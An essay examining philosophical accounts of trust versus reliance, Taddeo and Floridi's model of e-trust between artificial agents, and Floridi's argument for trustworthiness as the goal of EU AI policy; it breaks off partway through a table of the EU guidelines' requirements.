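# Trustworthy AI as a goal: Luciano Floridi's argument and the case that trust is the wrong standard

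## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

"Trustworthy AI" is a goal in the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo hold that people should judge AI by whether they can reasonably trust it, as did the European Commission's expert group on AI, on which Floridi sat. Their critics reply that people can rely on software but cannot trust it, and that the standard should be reliability or accountability instead.

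Much of the disagreement is about what "trust" means. Freiman (2022) points out in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* that economists usually discuss trust as calculation and risk assessment, while sociologists discuss it as what makes social interaction possible. Philosophers have mostly worked from trust between two people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* takes that as the model case, and treats talk of trusting a government or a robot as coherent only where such trust shares important features with trust in a person.

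### A trusts B to do X

Philosophers usually treat trust as a three-part relation, in which A (the trustor) trusts B (the trustee) to do X. The political scientist Russell Hardin described it this way in 2002. The task matters because people seldom trust anyone to do everything. Someone can trust a neighbour to feed the cat and still refuse to lend them money. Similarly, the question "do you trust AI?" has no clear answer unless the system and the task are specified.

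Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which started the modern philosophical interest in trust, used a slightly different form: A trusts B with some valued thing C. Entrusting something means giving the trustee discretion, since the trustor cannot specify in advance everything the trustee should do. That discretion has limits. In Baier's example, a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention. Baier conceded that the three-place form distorts some cases, where it is hard to identify a definite C, but still judged it more helpful than not. The idea that B looks after C can also be a stretch. Someone who walks into dark library stacks trusts the strangers there with bodily safety, and perhaps a wallet, but the strangers look after these things only in a very weak sense.

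Discretion is also risky, because a trustee can abuse it and pass the damage off as an honest mistake. A trustor therefore accepts some vulnerability and counts on the trustee to be competent and willing. Past a certain point, the more closely the trustor monitors and constrains the trustee, the less trust remains. Trust is appealing in practice because it needs less of this monitoring. Threats and deceit can also make people dependable, but Simpson (2023) argues in *The Value of Trust* that they take constant watching and enforcement, and that they stop working once the other person sees through the deceit or escapes the threat.

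### What trust adds to reliance

Baier distinguished trust, which depends on the other person's goodwill toward the trustor, from mere reliance, which may depend on the other person's settled habits, fear, or some motive unrelated to the person relying. Baier discussed a case in which somebody has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, and they may count on newly hired guards to frighten off poisoners. Baier's point was that people can still rely on others after they stop trusting them. A blackmailer also relies on the victim's reactions, and a comedian on the audience's, without needing to trust anyone.

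Baier's best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have had some reason to be disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they had relied on his routine and not on any concern he had for them.

In 1994 the philosopher Richard Holton built an account of trust around this contrast. For Holton, to rely on something is to plan on the supposition that it will happen, as anyone can with an alarm clock. To trust someone is to rely on them from what he calls the participant stance, treating them as a person responsible for their actions and being ready to feel betrayed, not just disappointed, if they fail. Holton's account also avoids a problem with Baier's, which seems to count a confidence trickster as trusting the victim because the trickster relies on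 the victim's goodwill. On Holton's account this is not trust, because the trickster has no standing to feel betrayed if the victim refuses to pay.

In everyday English, people don't always distinguish trust from reliance. They say that they trust the car to start or the ice to hold. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, calls this the predictive sense of trust, meaning reliance plus a belief that things will turn out well, and holds that such trust can end in disappointment but never in betrayal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, many philosophers would go further and deny that a person who sits down trusts the chair at all.

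Holton's test has weak spots. The philosopher Karen Jones objected that betrayal seems the wrong response when a trustee fails by pure accident. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting misuse, hoping to teach responsibility. If it goes wrong, they are probably only disappointed, yet many philosophers still call this trust. Katherine Hawley described the opposite case, in which her partner has come to rely on her to cook dinner every night. The partner treats her as a responsible person, but she never took the job on and would not want it to become a matter of trust. So the test identifies the feelings that go with trust but not when a trustor has a right to them. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises the more basic puzzle of how trust could involve reliance at all, given that reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. Most of the literature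 nonetheless treats trust as reliance plus some further ingredient.

An example from Nancy Nyquist Potter, published in 2002, shows why so many philosophers want that further ingredient. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he believes he would otherwise face legal sanctions. The women can predict his conduct and plan around it. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, many theorists would call him reliable but not trustworthy. The entry explains this using Holton's contrast between disappointment and betrayal: the employer could disappoint women who know his motive, but he could not betray them.

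### Prediction, goodwill, commitment

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) tests AI against the leading definitions of trust. It divides explanations of what trust adds to reliance into rational, affective and normative accounts.

Rational accounts of trust add the least to reliance. *The practice of trust* quotes the sociologist Diego Gambetta's 1988 definition, on which calling someone trustworthy means thinking it likely enough that they will do something helpful, or at least harmless, for cooperation to be worth considering. Their motive doesn't matter, so Potter's employer is trustworthy as long as the law is effectively enforced, and little prevents us from applying the same definition to a navigation app.

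Hardin's version, the "encapsulated interest" account, requires more. The trustee values the continuation of the relationship, and so has a selfish reason to take the trustor's interests seriously. Hardin sets this out in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), in a passage reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. Farrell (2004) reports in *Trust, Distrust, and Power* that Hardin also denied that trust has any place where one person holds a gun to another's head, because the gunman is too sure of what the victim will do. Potter's employer fails Hardin's condition, since he would happily be rid of the women if the law let him. The Stanford entry therefore changes the story so that the employer wants the women to stay, because he likes to daydream about having sex with them, and looks after enough of their interests to keep them. He is trustworthy on Hardin's account,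 though the women would disagree if they knew his motive. Hardin's account also fits Ryan's heading only partly, because it requires a self-interested motive, whereas a rational account in Ryan's sense does not depend on motive.

Affective accounts of trust, such as Baier's, require goodwill, though *Trust and Antitrust* allows that the goodwill might be minimal and offers this definition only as a first approximation. In the later lectures in *Trust*, Baier held that trust is a matter of belief, feeling and will together, so a purely intellectual estimate of someone's conduct would leave part of it out. In 1996, Karen Jones added a second condition, that the trustor expects the trustee to be favourably moved by the thought that the trustor is counting on them. Jones needed this condition to explain why people sometimes refuse trust, since they mind being counted on uninvited even though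 they don't mind being thought well-meaning. Jones also concluded, in a line Freiman quotes, that "trusting is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery".

People seem to trust without assuming goodwill, which is a problem for accounts of trust based on it. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions, for example, need not suppose that the stranger feels any warmth towards them. Jones at first broadened "goodwill" to include conscientiousness and common decency, but later decided that the broadened term meant little more than "some positive motive" and abandoned the account. In Jones's later view, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a compelling reason to act. This view allows a wider range of motives but, unlike Baier's account, requires the trustee to know that someone is counting on them.

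Normative accounts start from what the trustee ought to do. Hawley argued in 2014 that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it. The commitment may be tacit, come with a role, or be unwelcome. It can also be owed to someone other than the trustor, as when a parent trusts their daughter's friend to keep a promise to her of a lift home from a party. This explains the dinner case, because the cook had no commitment to cook. Andrew Kirton replied in 2020 with a case about an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The rescuers had a duty to save officers first, but the sailor, struggling in the water while the officers sat in lifeboats, trusted them to ignore it. They followed the duty, and the sailor felt betrayed. If this was trust, the sailor was trusting the rescuers to break a commitment.

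The British philosopher Onora O'Neill belongs only loosely to this group. She agrees that trust need not presume goodwill, but the earlier Stanford entry also cites her, alongside Hardin, for the view that social constraints can make people trustworthy, which is hard to reconcile with Potter's verdict on the employer.

Hawley's account is also hard to reconcile with it. Hawley held that a person is trustworthy in some respect if they act in line with their commitment in that respect, "regardless of motive". An employer who treats staff decently out of fear has therefore still met his commitment to do so. Margaret Urban Walker, another philosopher in the normative camp, listed "fear of penalties for poor performance" among the motives compatible with trustworthiness. Ryan describes the normative account more strictly, requiring the trustee to act from the commitment. Requiring the trustee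 to have a commitment is different from requiring it to act from goodwill or from a commitment that it recognises, which is the motive condition. Baier and the early Jones impose the motive condition, as does Ryan's normative account, while Hawley requires only the commitment. An argument that a machine lacks the right motives therefore counts against trusting it on some accounts but not on Hawley's, although Hawley's raises the question of whether a machine can have commitments at all.

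Simpson doubts that there is one correct account of trust, though most philosophers still look for one. People apply the word "trust" inventively to new situations, and trust takes several forms. Simpson thinks the useful question is which form matters for a given purpose, and why. If Simpson is right, a proof that software cannot receive one kind of trust does not settle whether another kind would serve as a standard for policy.

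Baier's definition explicitly covers artificial persons such as firms and nations, so someone who doubts that anyone can trust a chatbot may still trust or distrust the company that runs it.

### Whether people trust, and whether they should

Trust is an attitude of the trustor. Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee. Either can exist without the other, which gives four combinations.

| | Trustee deserves trust | Trustee does not deserve trust |
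|---|---|---|
| **People trust** | Well-placed trust: a patient follows a competent, honest doctor | Misplaced trust: a patient follows a plausible quack |
| **People do not trust** | Misplaced mistrust: a patient ignores the competent doctor | Well-placed mistrust: a patient avoids the quack |

O'Neill, whom Ryan quotes, thinks it is common both to trust deceivers and to fail to trust trustworthy people. She therefore thinks the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. An advertising campaign that made everyone trust a product would not change the product, and it would do harm if the product was bad.

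Simpson, however, collects a large body of survey research in which people who say that "most people can be trusted" report better health and live longer, and societies with many such people have stronger economies and less crime. These findings are correlations, and they concern trust in people in general rather than in a particular person or product. One of the studies found that too much trust lowers a person's income. Simpson reaches a conclusion close to O'Neill's, that trust should normally follow the evidence, so that people trust those who are trustworthy and not others.

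The Stanford entry distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good grounds, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who really is trustworthy. Evidence can mislead, so a careful patient may have good reason to trust a doctor who turns out to be a fraud. Whether people can *reasonably* trust AI therefore depends on the grounds available to them as well as on how the system behaves.

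The bottom row of the table also includes cases without suspicion. Jones noted that "various forms of relying on and taking for granted" lie between trust and distrust. Someone who declines to trust a machine may keep using it every day without distrusting it.

The two rival standards are reliability and accountability. Reliability is how dependably a system does a stated task under stated conditions. Accountability is an arrangement in which identified people or bodies must answer for outcomes and others can sanction them. Potter's example contains both. The employer is accountable under employment law, and he treats the women reliably, though few of them would call him trustworthy.

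## Taddeo's and Floridi's account of trust between agents without minds

Mariarosaria Taddeo started by asking what trust could be between two pieces of software that have no feelings or motives, whereas most philosophers start from trust between two people. In *The case for e-trust* (2010), she and Luciano Floridi use "e-trust" to mean trust that develops in digital settings or involves artificial agents, such as satnavs, drones and robot companions. The term covers a person buying from a stranger on eBay as well as two programs exchanging data.

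Some writers doubt that trust can arise online. Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2001 that the lack of physical contact, and of the moral and social pressure that comes with it, hinders trust. In *The case of online trust* (2010), Turilli, Vaccaro and Taddeo reply that people can trust an online identity if it persists over time and there is enough data to assess its reputation. Taddeo's model of trust between programs also rests on reputation.

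### A track record and a threshold

The model comes from Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010). Its agents are programs that act in some environment, adapt to changes in it and pursue goals. Taddeo chose them because they are simpler than people, who trust for many economic and psychological reasons that vary with the situation. A program's designer sets either its criteria for trusting or the rules by which it learns them, so an observer can know exactly what those criteria are. Taddeo also assumes that the agents are rational in the economist's sense, meaning that each has consistent preferences and picks the option it ranks highest. She grants that human trust involves more than rational choice and leaves that for later in the paper.

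Suppose one agent, the trustor, could hand a task to another agent, the candidate. The trustor looks up the candidate's past attempts at tasks with a similar goal and calculates the fraction that succeeded. This fraction is the candidate's trustworthiness, and the trustor trusts only candidates that score above a threshold.

The designer can fix the threshold, or the agents can calculate it from the average performance in the system. Taddeo sets it above that average. The threshold also has a minimum, which depends on the risk and benefit to the trustor of doing the task itself. A rational agent gains nothing by delegating a task if this brings more risk than doing it itself, for the same benefit.

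For example, suppose a travel-booking program needs flight prices. When it searches for them itself, it gets the right price 80% of the time. Three other programs can do the search instead, and a wrong price does the same harm whichever program supplies it.

| Candidate | Record | Trustworthiness | Better than acting alone (0.80)? | Above the threshold (0.90)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 190 of 200 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
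| C | 85 of 100 | 0.85 | Yes | No |
| D | 30 of 40 | 0.75 | No | No |

The average of the three scores is 0.85, so a designer might set the threshold at 0.90. The booking program then trusts B. It may still use C, which does the job better than the program could alone, but because it doesn't trust C, it would have to check C's prices. It has no reason to use D.

B's score covers only flight prices. In Taddeo's example, an agent that is good at collecting data about someone's purchases may be bad at protecting that person's privacy. An agent with no record cannot be a trustee yet, although others can still deal with it. Taddeo compares this to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who deal with each other before they have grounds for trust. The trustor need not have dealt with the agent before, because the record includes what the agent did alone or for others. Taddeo compares this to Web of Trust,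 a service that pools users' ratings of websites so that first-time visitors can consult them.

The ratio does not reflect the number of attempts, so a newcomer with one success in one attempt would score 1.0 and outrank B. The floor also gives little protection to a trustor that cannot do the task at all, unless failure would leave it worse off than not trying. Such a trustor depends on the average, and if all the candidates are poor, the best of them could still pass.

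### Why Taddeo treats trust as a property of a relation

Taddeo then defines e-trust for two agents, a trustor that has a goal and a trustee that is able to act towards it. If the trustor chooses to reach the goal through the trustee's action, and rationally selects the trustee because of its trustworthiness, e-trust is the property their relation has of minimising the trustor's effort and commitment.

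In symbols, P(A, B, g) means that buyer A purchases good g from seller B. This is a first-order relation, since it holds between the agents and the good. Taddeo writes trust as T(P(A, B, g)), where T is a second-order property, meaning a property of the purchase and not of the people or programs involved. Similarly, "hasty" in "a hasty purchase" describes how the purchase happens, not a further relation between the buyer and the seller.

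The alternative is that A and B stand in two separate relations, the purchase P(A, B, g) and trust T(A, B). Taddeo objects that T(A, B) would mean A trusts B in general, for any task. Trusting a seller on eBay would then mean trusting them to be a good lawyer or a good astronaut. Someone might answer that A trusts B in general, but only to be an honest seller. Taddeo replies that trust then applies to every sale between A and B in which B is supposed to act honestly, so it is still a property of those sales.

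The lawyer argument works against treating trust as a two-place relation, but not against the usual three-place one. "A trusts B to sell honestly" does not imply "A trusts B to give legal advice", and we don't need a second-order property to block the inference. Taddeo's argument therefore shows that trust is relative to a task, not that it cannot be a relation.

The better reason for the second-order form is that it includes the effects of trust in the definition. A purchase can happen with or without trust, but a buyer who does not trust the seller has to spend time checking the seller's reliability, while one who does can leave the work to the seller without supervising it. Taddeo complains that earlier accounts looked only at the trustor's beliefs and so did not explain how trust changes agents' behavior.

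A drawback of Taddeo's definition is that there is no trust until the trustor delegates something, so a shopper who thinks highly of a seller but has nothing to buy does not yet trust the seller. On most accounts, trust is an attitude, which the shopper could have for years without placing an order.

### A formula for the level of e-trust

The more an agent trusts, the less it spends on doing the task or watching someone else do it. A program's time and energy are measurable, so Taddeo proposes to work back from the spending to the level of trust:

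y = (1 − 2x)³

Here x is the level of resources the trustor uses, from 0 to 1, and y is the level of e-trust, from 1 (full trust) to −1 (full distrust). Taddeo allows other odd powers in place of the cube, so the table also gives values for the fifth power.

| Resources used (x) | e-trust with power 3 | e-trust with power 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.328 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
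| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.125 | −0.031 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |

A relation involves trust when y is positive, is neutral when y is zero, and involves distrust when y is negative. In a relation of distrust, the trustor closely supervises the other agent or ends up replacing it.

Taddeo stipulates this formula without fitting it to data on how any agents behave, and the definition of e-trust does not imply it. A straight line, y = 1 − 2x, would also fall from 1 to −1 and sort relations into the same three groups. The exponent allows for other influences, such as the context and the urgency of the task, and Taddeo recommends a higher exponent for a friendlier context.

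According to the paper, a higher power means a lower level of e-trust for the same resources, but this is true only when x is between 0 and 0.5. Above 0.5 the expression in brackets is negative, so a higher power brings the result closer to zero and the level of e-trust rises. At x = 0.75 it rises from −0.125 to −0.031. This also conflicts with the reason Taddeo gives for the power. Agents have less to guard against in a friendly context, so the resources they do spend on supervision should be a stronger sign that trust is missing. The formula fits this reasoning when x is below 0.5, but above 0.5 it gives a milder level of distrust for heavy supervision in a friendly context than for the same supervision in a dangerous one.

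The formula also leaves out two parts of the definition, the success ratio and the threshold. It measures how few resources the trustor uses, not whether the trustor has good grounds for using so few. An overloaded program that skipped its checks for lack of time would score close to 1. Taddeo suggests that systems for managing e-trust could use the formula to detect distrust, but they would also need the trustee's record to tell well-placed trust from neglect.

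### Levels of abstraction and human trust

To extend the model to people, Taddeo uses a method from Floridi's *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2008). Floridi had developed it with the computer scientist J. W. Sanders, and their *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004) gives the definitions. An observable is a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of which feature it represents. The values for the colour of a traffic light in Rome might be red, amber and green. Oxford needs a fourth value because red and amber light up together for part of the cycle. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. A wine taster's level includes bouquet and acidity, while a buyer's includes region, vintage and price. Both describe the same wine, and the appropriate level depends on the purpose.

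Taddeo applies this to two customers who let a bank pay their bills. One has read reviews, had a good impression of an employee and seen that the bank has paid every bill so far. The other picked a bank indiscriminately and would rather take a high risk than think about it. Taddeo counts both as trusting the bank because both delegate the task without supervising it. They differ in how they assess trustworthiness and in what they gain.

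The general definition therefore leaves those details out. At this higher level of abstraction, the trustor only has to consider the trustee trustworthy, by whatever criteria, and the relation is advantageous for the trustor. A lower level of abstraction specifies the criteria and benefits for each case. Taddeo compares this to looking at a map first with the naked eye, when it could be a map of any city, and then with a magnifying glass.

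The gullible customer fits this definition badly, because someone who does not want to think about whether the bank is trustworthy has hardly judged that it is. The word "advantageous" also causes trouble if the bank turns out to be a fraud, since the customer trusted it and was harmed by the relation. The definition can allow for misplaced trust only if the advantage is the effort saved at the time, whatever happens afterwards.

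The general definition does not mention motive, which is important for the dispute about AI. Without goodwill in the definition, Annette Baier's contrast between trust and mere reliance disappears at this level. Taddeo could bring goodwill back at a lower level, as one of the criteria people use to judge each other, but Baier would want more than that, since she made goodwill part of trust itself. The two sides disagree about which level is right for defining trust, and the method alone does not settle this. *On Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2014) asks a more basic question, whether it is clear what a level of abstraction is and how to specify one.

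### Agents without mental states

Taddeo's account also needs a definition of agency that a program can meet. This comes from Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), which sets three conditions. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state; autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes. None of these requires beliefs, feelings or free will. Floridi and Sanders also argue for a "mind-less morality", in which a program can be a source of good or evil, and in that sense a moral agent, without being responsible for what it does.

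Whether something meets the conditions for agency depends on the level of abstraction. Menace, a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961, played noughts and crosses using about 300 matchboxes, one for each position. Each box held coloured beads standing for possible moves, and the operator chose Menace's move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. The operator removed the beads for the moves played after a loss and added more of them after a draw or a win. Eventually Menace stopped losing. Someone who watches a series of games sees its play change with experience, so at that level Menace is adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who can also see into the boxes sees one fixed rule applied to changing numbers of beads, so at that level it is not an agent. By the same reasoning, learning software could be an agent for its users but not for engineers who can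 read all of its code.

Floridi has since applied the idea to modern AI. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, point out that a dishwasher can clean dishes as well as a person without using the same method or needing any intelligence. They describe AI as "a reservoir of smart agency on tap". Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, says the same of large language models such as ChatGPT, which in his view process the form of texts and not their meaning. Floridi argues that these models are new because people have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to understand anything.

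Wong (2025) objects that writers on artificial agents, including Floridi, give ethical and practical reasons for treating AI systems as agents but assume that artificial agency is possible. The objection seems fairer to the 2023 essay than to Floridi's work with Sanders, which sets out conditions for describing something as an agent at a chosen level of abstraction. But a reader who thinks that acting requires intentions can accept that Menace meets those conditions and still deny that it acts.

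Floridi holds that AI systems have no mental states. If he is right, they have no goodwill and recognise no commitments, so they fail the motive condition for trust. He and Taddeo can speak of trusting AI systems only because their definition of trust does not include that condition.

### "Trust and forget"

In *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (2017), Taddeo applied the general definition to whole societies. She gives the example of Alice telling Bob that the grocery store is closed. Bob trusts her, so he doesn't walk there to check or ask how she knows. Delegation without supervision is the mark of trust, and Taddeo argues that societies depend on it. If nobody trusted doctors, teachers or drivers, people would spend much of their time checking other people's work and neglect their own. Too much trust is also dangerous, because it can leave a system without control or coordination.

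Taddeo thinks that people in digital societies have gone from expecting to rely on technology to expecting to trust it, including with decisions about hiring and parole. They then stop noticing the technology until something goes badly wrong, a pattern she calls "trust and forget". Her main example is COMPAS, software used in the United States to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the software had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk.

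This case is a bigger problem for the 2010 model than Taddeo acknowledges. A court that considered only how often the scores were right overall, which is what the success ratio measures, would have missed the difference between the two groups. The defendants harmed by the errors were also not the trustors. The model protects an agent that chooses to delegate, but does not account for a third person affected by the delegation.

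Taddeo's remedy is mostly legal and political. On-screen warnings that an algorithm has selected the search results can help, but she regards such design fixes as piecemeal. She asks for rules that make the use of these technologies transparent, require meaningful human oversight and assign liability to designers, providers and users. Checking every run of an algorithm would take so much time that nobody could use it. Under her proposal, users could presumably keep delegating without supervision because institutions would do some of the supervising for them. The users' trust would then be justified largely by the conduct of those institutions, as well as by the software's record.

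### Does a good record guarantee anything?

Taddeo writes that high trustworthiness "guarantees" an agent's future good behaviour, and compares it to the founding date under a firm's name, as in "Smith & Son 1878". "Guarantees" is too strong even by the paper's own standards, since Taddeo elsewhere treats trustworthiness as a probability and acknowledges that a low risk remains. A record is good evidence if the task, the conditions and the agent stay much the same, but a firm founded in 1878 may have new owners. Artificial agents are adaptable by definition and can change their own rules, so an agent may have earned its record under rules it no longer follows. A seller could also build up a high score on cheap items and then cheat on an expensive one, and until then its record would look just like an honest seller's.

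The other doubt is whether the model describes trust or only reliance without supervision. It requires more than bare reliance, since the trustor must assess a record and then stop checking. But Kant's neighbours, Baier's example of reliance without trust, come close to meeting this requirement. Taddeo writes of the risk of being "betrayed" by a trustee, yet the model does not distinguish betrayal from ordinary failure. In the 2017 article she says that a computer trusts a phone when the two exchange information, which many philosophers would take as a sign that her definition is too broad.

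Like Diego Gambetta's rational account of trust, the model ignores motive. This is a strength for its original purpose, because a designer of trading programs needs to know when one program should stop checking another and can use a success ratio with a threshold to decide. But the model gives much less support to the claim that people can trust AI the way they trust each other.

### Why Taddeo and Floridi rejected trust in cybersecurity

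In *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019), Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi applied the definition to AI that defends computer systems and concluded that trust in such AI is unwarranted. The article defines trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how the trustee carries it out, and reliance as delegating with some control, including the power to stop the task. Because the two differ in supervision, trust is an alternative to reliance rather than a richer form of it.

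The argument follows the 2010 model closely. Trust is justified only if the trustor can estimate from past behaviour how likely the trustee is to perform, and if that likelihood is high enough. In cybersecurity the trustor cannot make this estimate, because a system's past record does not predict how it will cope with a new attack or rule out that someone has already tampered with it. The systems also keep learning, and their workings are hard to inspect. Nobody can properly assess their trustworthiness, so they should always be supervised.

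Taddeo and colleagues ask for "reliable AI", meaning AI that can do the job but stays under human control, rather than an end to using AI for these tasks. They make three recommendations. Suppliers should build and train the systems in house, on data they have collected and checked themselves. They should train each system against another designed to make it fail. After deployment, they should monitor it continuously by running a clone under controlled conditions and raising an alert when the deployed system diverges from the clone. Taddeo and colleagues accept that this may cost too much for many ordinary businesses, but want national security and defence systems to meet all three requirements.

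The conclusion is consistent with the earlier work and shows that the definition can rule out trust as well as confirm it. It also removes much of what made trust attractive, because in 2010 e-trust was meant to save the trustor's resources, and a permanently running clone uses a lot of them. By Taddeo's formula, supervision that took more than half of the available resources would count as distrust, however well the system performed.

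It is less clear how far the conclusion extends beyond cybersecurity. Deliberate attackers make a system's past record especially weak evidence in that field, and a system that reads handwritten postcodes faces fewer of them. But the article's other reasons, that the systems are opaque and keep learning, apply to AI in many fields. In those fields, the definition would require someone to show that a system's record still predicts its performance before withdrawing supervision.

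Taddeo and colleagues also call it "conceptually misleading" to write standards with the goal of trustworthy AI in cybersecurity, because a standard that encourages trust encourages people to give up control. They cite the European Commission's guidelines for AI among the initiatives that centre on trust. Floridi had sat on the expert group that published those guidelines seven months earlier.

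## The argument for making trustworthiness the goal of AI policy

Floridi made the policy case for trustworthy AI in May 2019, a month after the European Commission's expert group published its guidelines. Floridi's *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* is a two-page comment in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* that defends the guidelines against their first critics. He doesn't number his reasons, but put in order they run roughly as follows:

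1. AI could bring very large benefits to individuals, societies and the environment, so it would be unwise not to use it.
2. Unless AI works reliably, in ways that anyone can trust to be for the good of humanity and the environment, people may misuse, overuse or underuse it.
3. Uncertainty about what is ethical makes some people reckless and others too cautious.
4. Obeying the law is necessary but not enough to remove that uncertainty.
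5. Ethical principles can fill the gap, but there are so many competing lists that companies can choose whichever one justifies what they already do.
6. Europe therefore needs one authoritative public benchmark for what counts as trustworthy AI.

The first step is easier to defend than the others because it requires only that some uses of AI be highly beneficial, which few of the critics dispute. Floridi cites the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals as a sign of how many problems AI might help with.

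### Misuse, overuse and underuse

The second step predates the guidelines. Cowls and Floridi (2018) sketched it that June in *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) gave the full version in November in *AI4People*, the report of a European project whose scientific committee Floridi chaired. In their terms, misuse is wilful, as when criminals use AI to send scam emails, while overuse is inadvertent. Underuse happens when fear, ignorance or overreaction keeps a society from using AI as much as it should. They trace it to heavy-handed regulation, too little investment, or a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

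Suppose a hospital buys software that reads X-rays. An insurer with access to it could misuse it to find patients to drop. The hospital's doctors could overuse it and stop looking at the images themselves. A nearby hospital could underuse it by refusing to buy it, even though it would have caught tumours the staff miss. *AI4People* warns in particular about overuse by doctors, because if the profession loses its diagnostic skills, doctors can't take over when the software fails or someone attacks it.

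Making the software trustworthy helps most with underuse, because people have less reason to avoid software that deserves trust if they can tell that it does. It helps less with overuse, since a better system makes excessive reliance less harmful but also more tempting. It may not help with misuse at all, because dependable software is also more useful to the insurer. So the second step works only if "trustworthy" describes the people who use AI as well as the AI.

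"Underuse" also implies a judgement. Floridi and colleagues assume that "use" means good use, and they say that societies underuse AI for broadly the wrong reasons. This makes underuse bad by definition, but we can't tell from the definition whether a city that bans facial recognition has underused the technology or judged it correctly. Floridi and colleagues partly address this by recommending that governments consult the public about which tasks nobody should delegate to AI, which at least allows that a refusal may be right.

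Floridi offers no evidence for the third step, though the mechanism is easy to imagine. When nobody knows what counts as acceptable, a bold start-up can release its product anyway, while a cautious public agency waits for somebody else to go first. Agreed rules would restrain the start-up and reassure the agency. How often uncertainty has these effects is an empirical question, and a firm that knows what is ethical may still be reckless because it is profitable.

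*AI4People* also explains why trust matters to the organisations that build and buy AI. It claims that ethics offers them a "dual advantage" by helping them spot opportunities that society will welcome and avoid costly mistakes, including projects that are legal but that the public rejects. According to the paper, this works only where there is public trust and clear responsibility. People will accept AI only if they see real benefits and think that someone can prevent, limit or compensate for the harms. This argument treats trust as a condition for adoption, which is a reason to want people to trust AI but not yet a reason to make AI deserve it.

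### Law, ethics and the "supermarket of principles"

For the fourth step, Floridi compares the law to the rules of a game, which a player can follow and still play badly. The law may permit a hospital to leave a medical decision entirely to an algorithm, without supervision or explanation, but there may still be ethical reasons not to. There may also be ethical reasons to do more than the law requires, such as using a control system for central heating that keeps its environmental impact as low as possible. Sometimes people also need ethics to interpret an existing law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Floridi calls this "soft ethics", meaning what an organisation ought to do once it has complied with the law.

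These examples show that lawful conduct can be bad, but not that a voluntary standard is the best remedy, since a legislature could also change the law. Floridi answers that regulation may come too early, prescribe too much or stifle useful innovation, whereas ethical expectations are more flexible and can shape later laws. He says that AI needs both regulation and ethical expectations. But his answer is more convincing for new technology, whose risks legislators don't yet understand, than for familiar abuses that they could prohibit.

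The fifth step in Floridi's argument is that by 2019 there were already more than 70 frameworks and lists of principles for AI. He thought organisations were writing their own partly because they feared seeming to lag behind. He worried about a "supermarket of principles and values", where a company picks the ethics that fits its existing behaviour instead of changing it.

This is hard to reconcile with what he and his colleagues had found a year earlier. For *AI4People* they compared six prominent sets of principles, including the Asilomar AI Principles and a code proposed by a committee of the UK House of Lords. The sets contained 47 principles in all, but they were struck by how well the sets agreed and reduced the 47 to five. Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice came from medical ethics. The fifth, explicability, combines being able to understand how an AI system works with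 knowing who is responsible for how it works. A company would seem to gain little by shopping among lists that agree so well.

Both findings can be true, because lists that share a heading may disagree about what falls under it. For example, "justice" meant using AI to correct past discrimination in some passages, and sharing its benefits or preventing new harms in others. A company accused of unfairness could choose among these meanings and still endorse justice. Preventing this would require a mandatory benchmark with definite content, not just a shorter list of headings.

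*AI4People* recommended agreed metrics for the trustworthiness of AI products, including a "trust comparison index" that buyers could consult alongside the price, with certification to follow. It also proposed an EU oversight agency, perhaps modelled on the European Medicines Agency, to evaluate AI products scientifically, and a system for monitoring them after release. People harmed by AI would be able to seek redress, possibly through an ombudsperson and compulsory liability insurance. Floridi's 2019 comment keeps the benchmark but does not mention the agency.

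### The EU guidelines

The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, civil society and industry. The group released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes trustworthy AI as lawful, respecting all applicable laws and regulations; ethical, respecting ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and with regard to its social environment.

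The guidelines turn these components into seven requirements. The middle column below follows the summary Floridi reproduces. The right-hand column adds who or what would mainly have to change if an organisation failed the requirement.

| Requirement | What it asks for | What would mainly have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | AI supports people's agency and fundamental rights, and does not limit or misguide their autonomy | The system, and the people supervising it |
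| Robustness and safety | Algorithms are secure, reliable and able to cope with errors throughout their life cycle | The system |
| Privacy and data governance | Citizens have full control over their own data, and nobody uses it to harm them or discriminate against them | The organisation holding the data |
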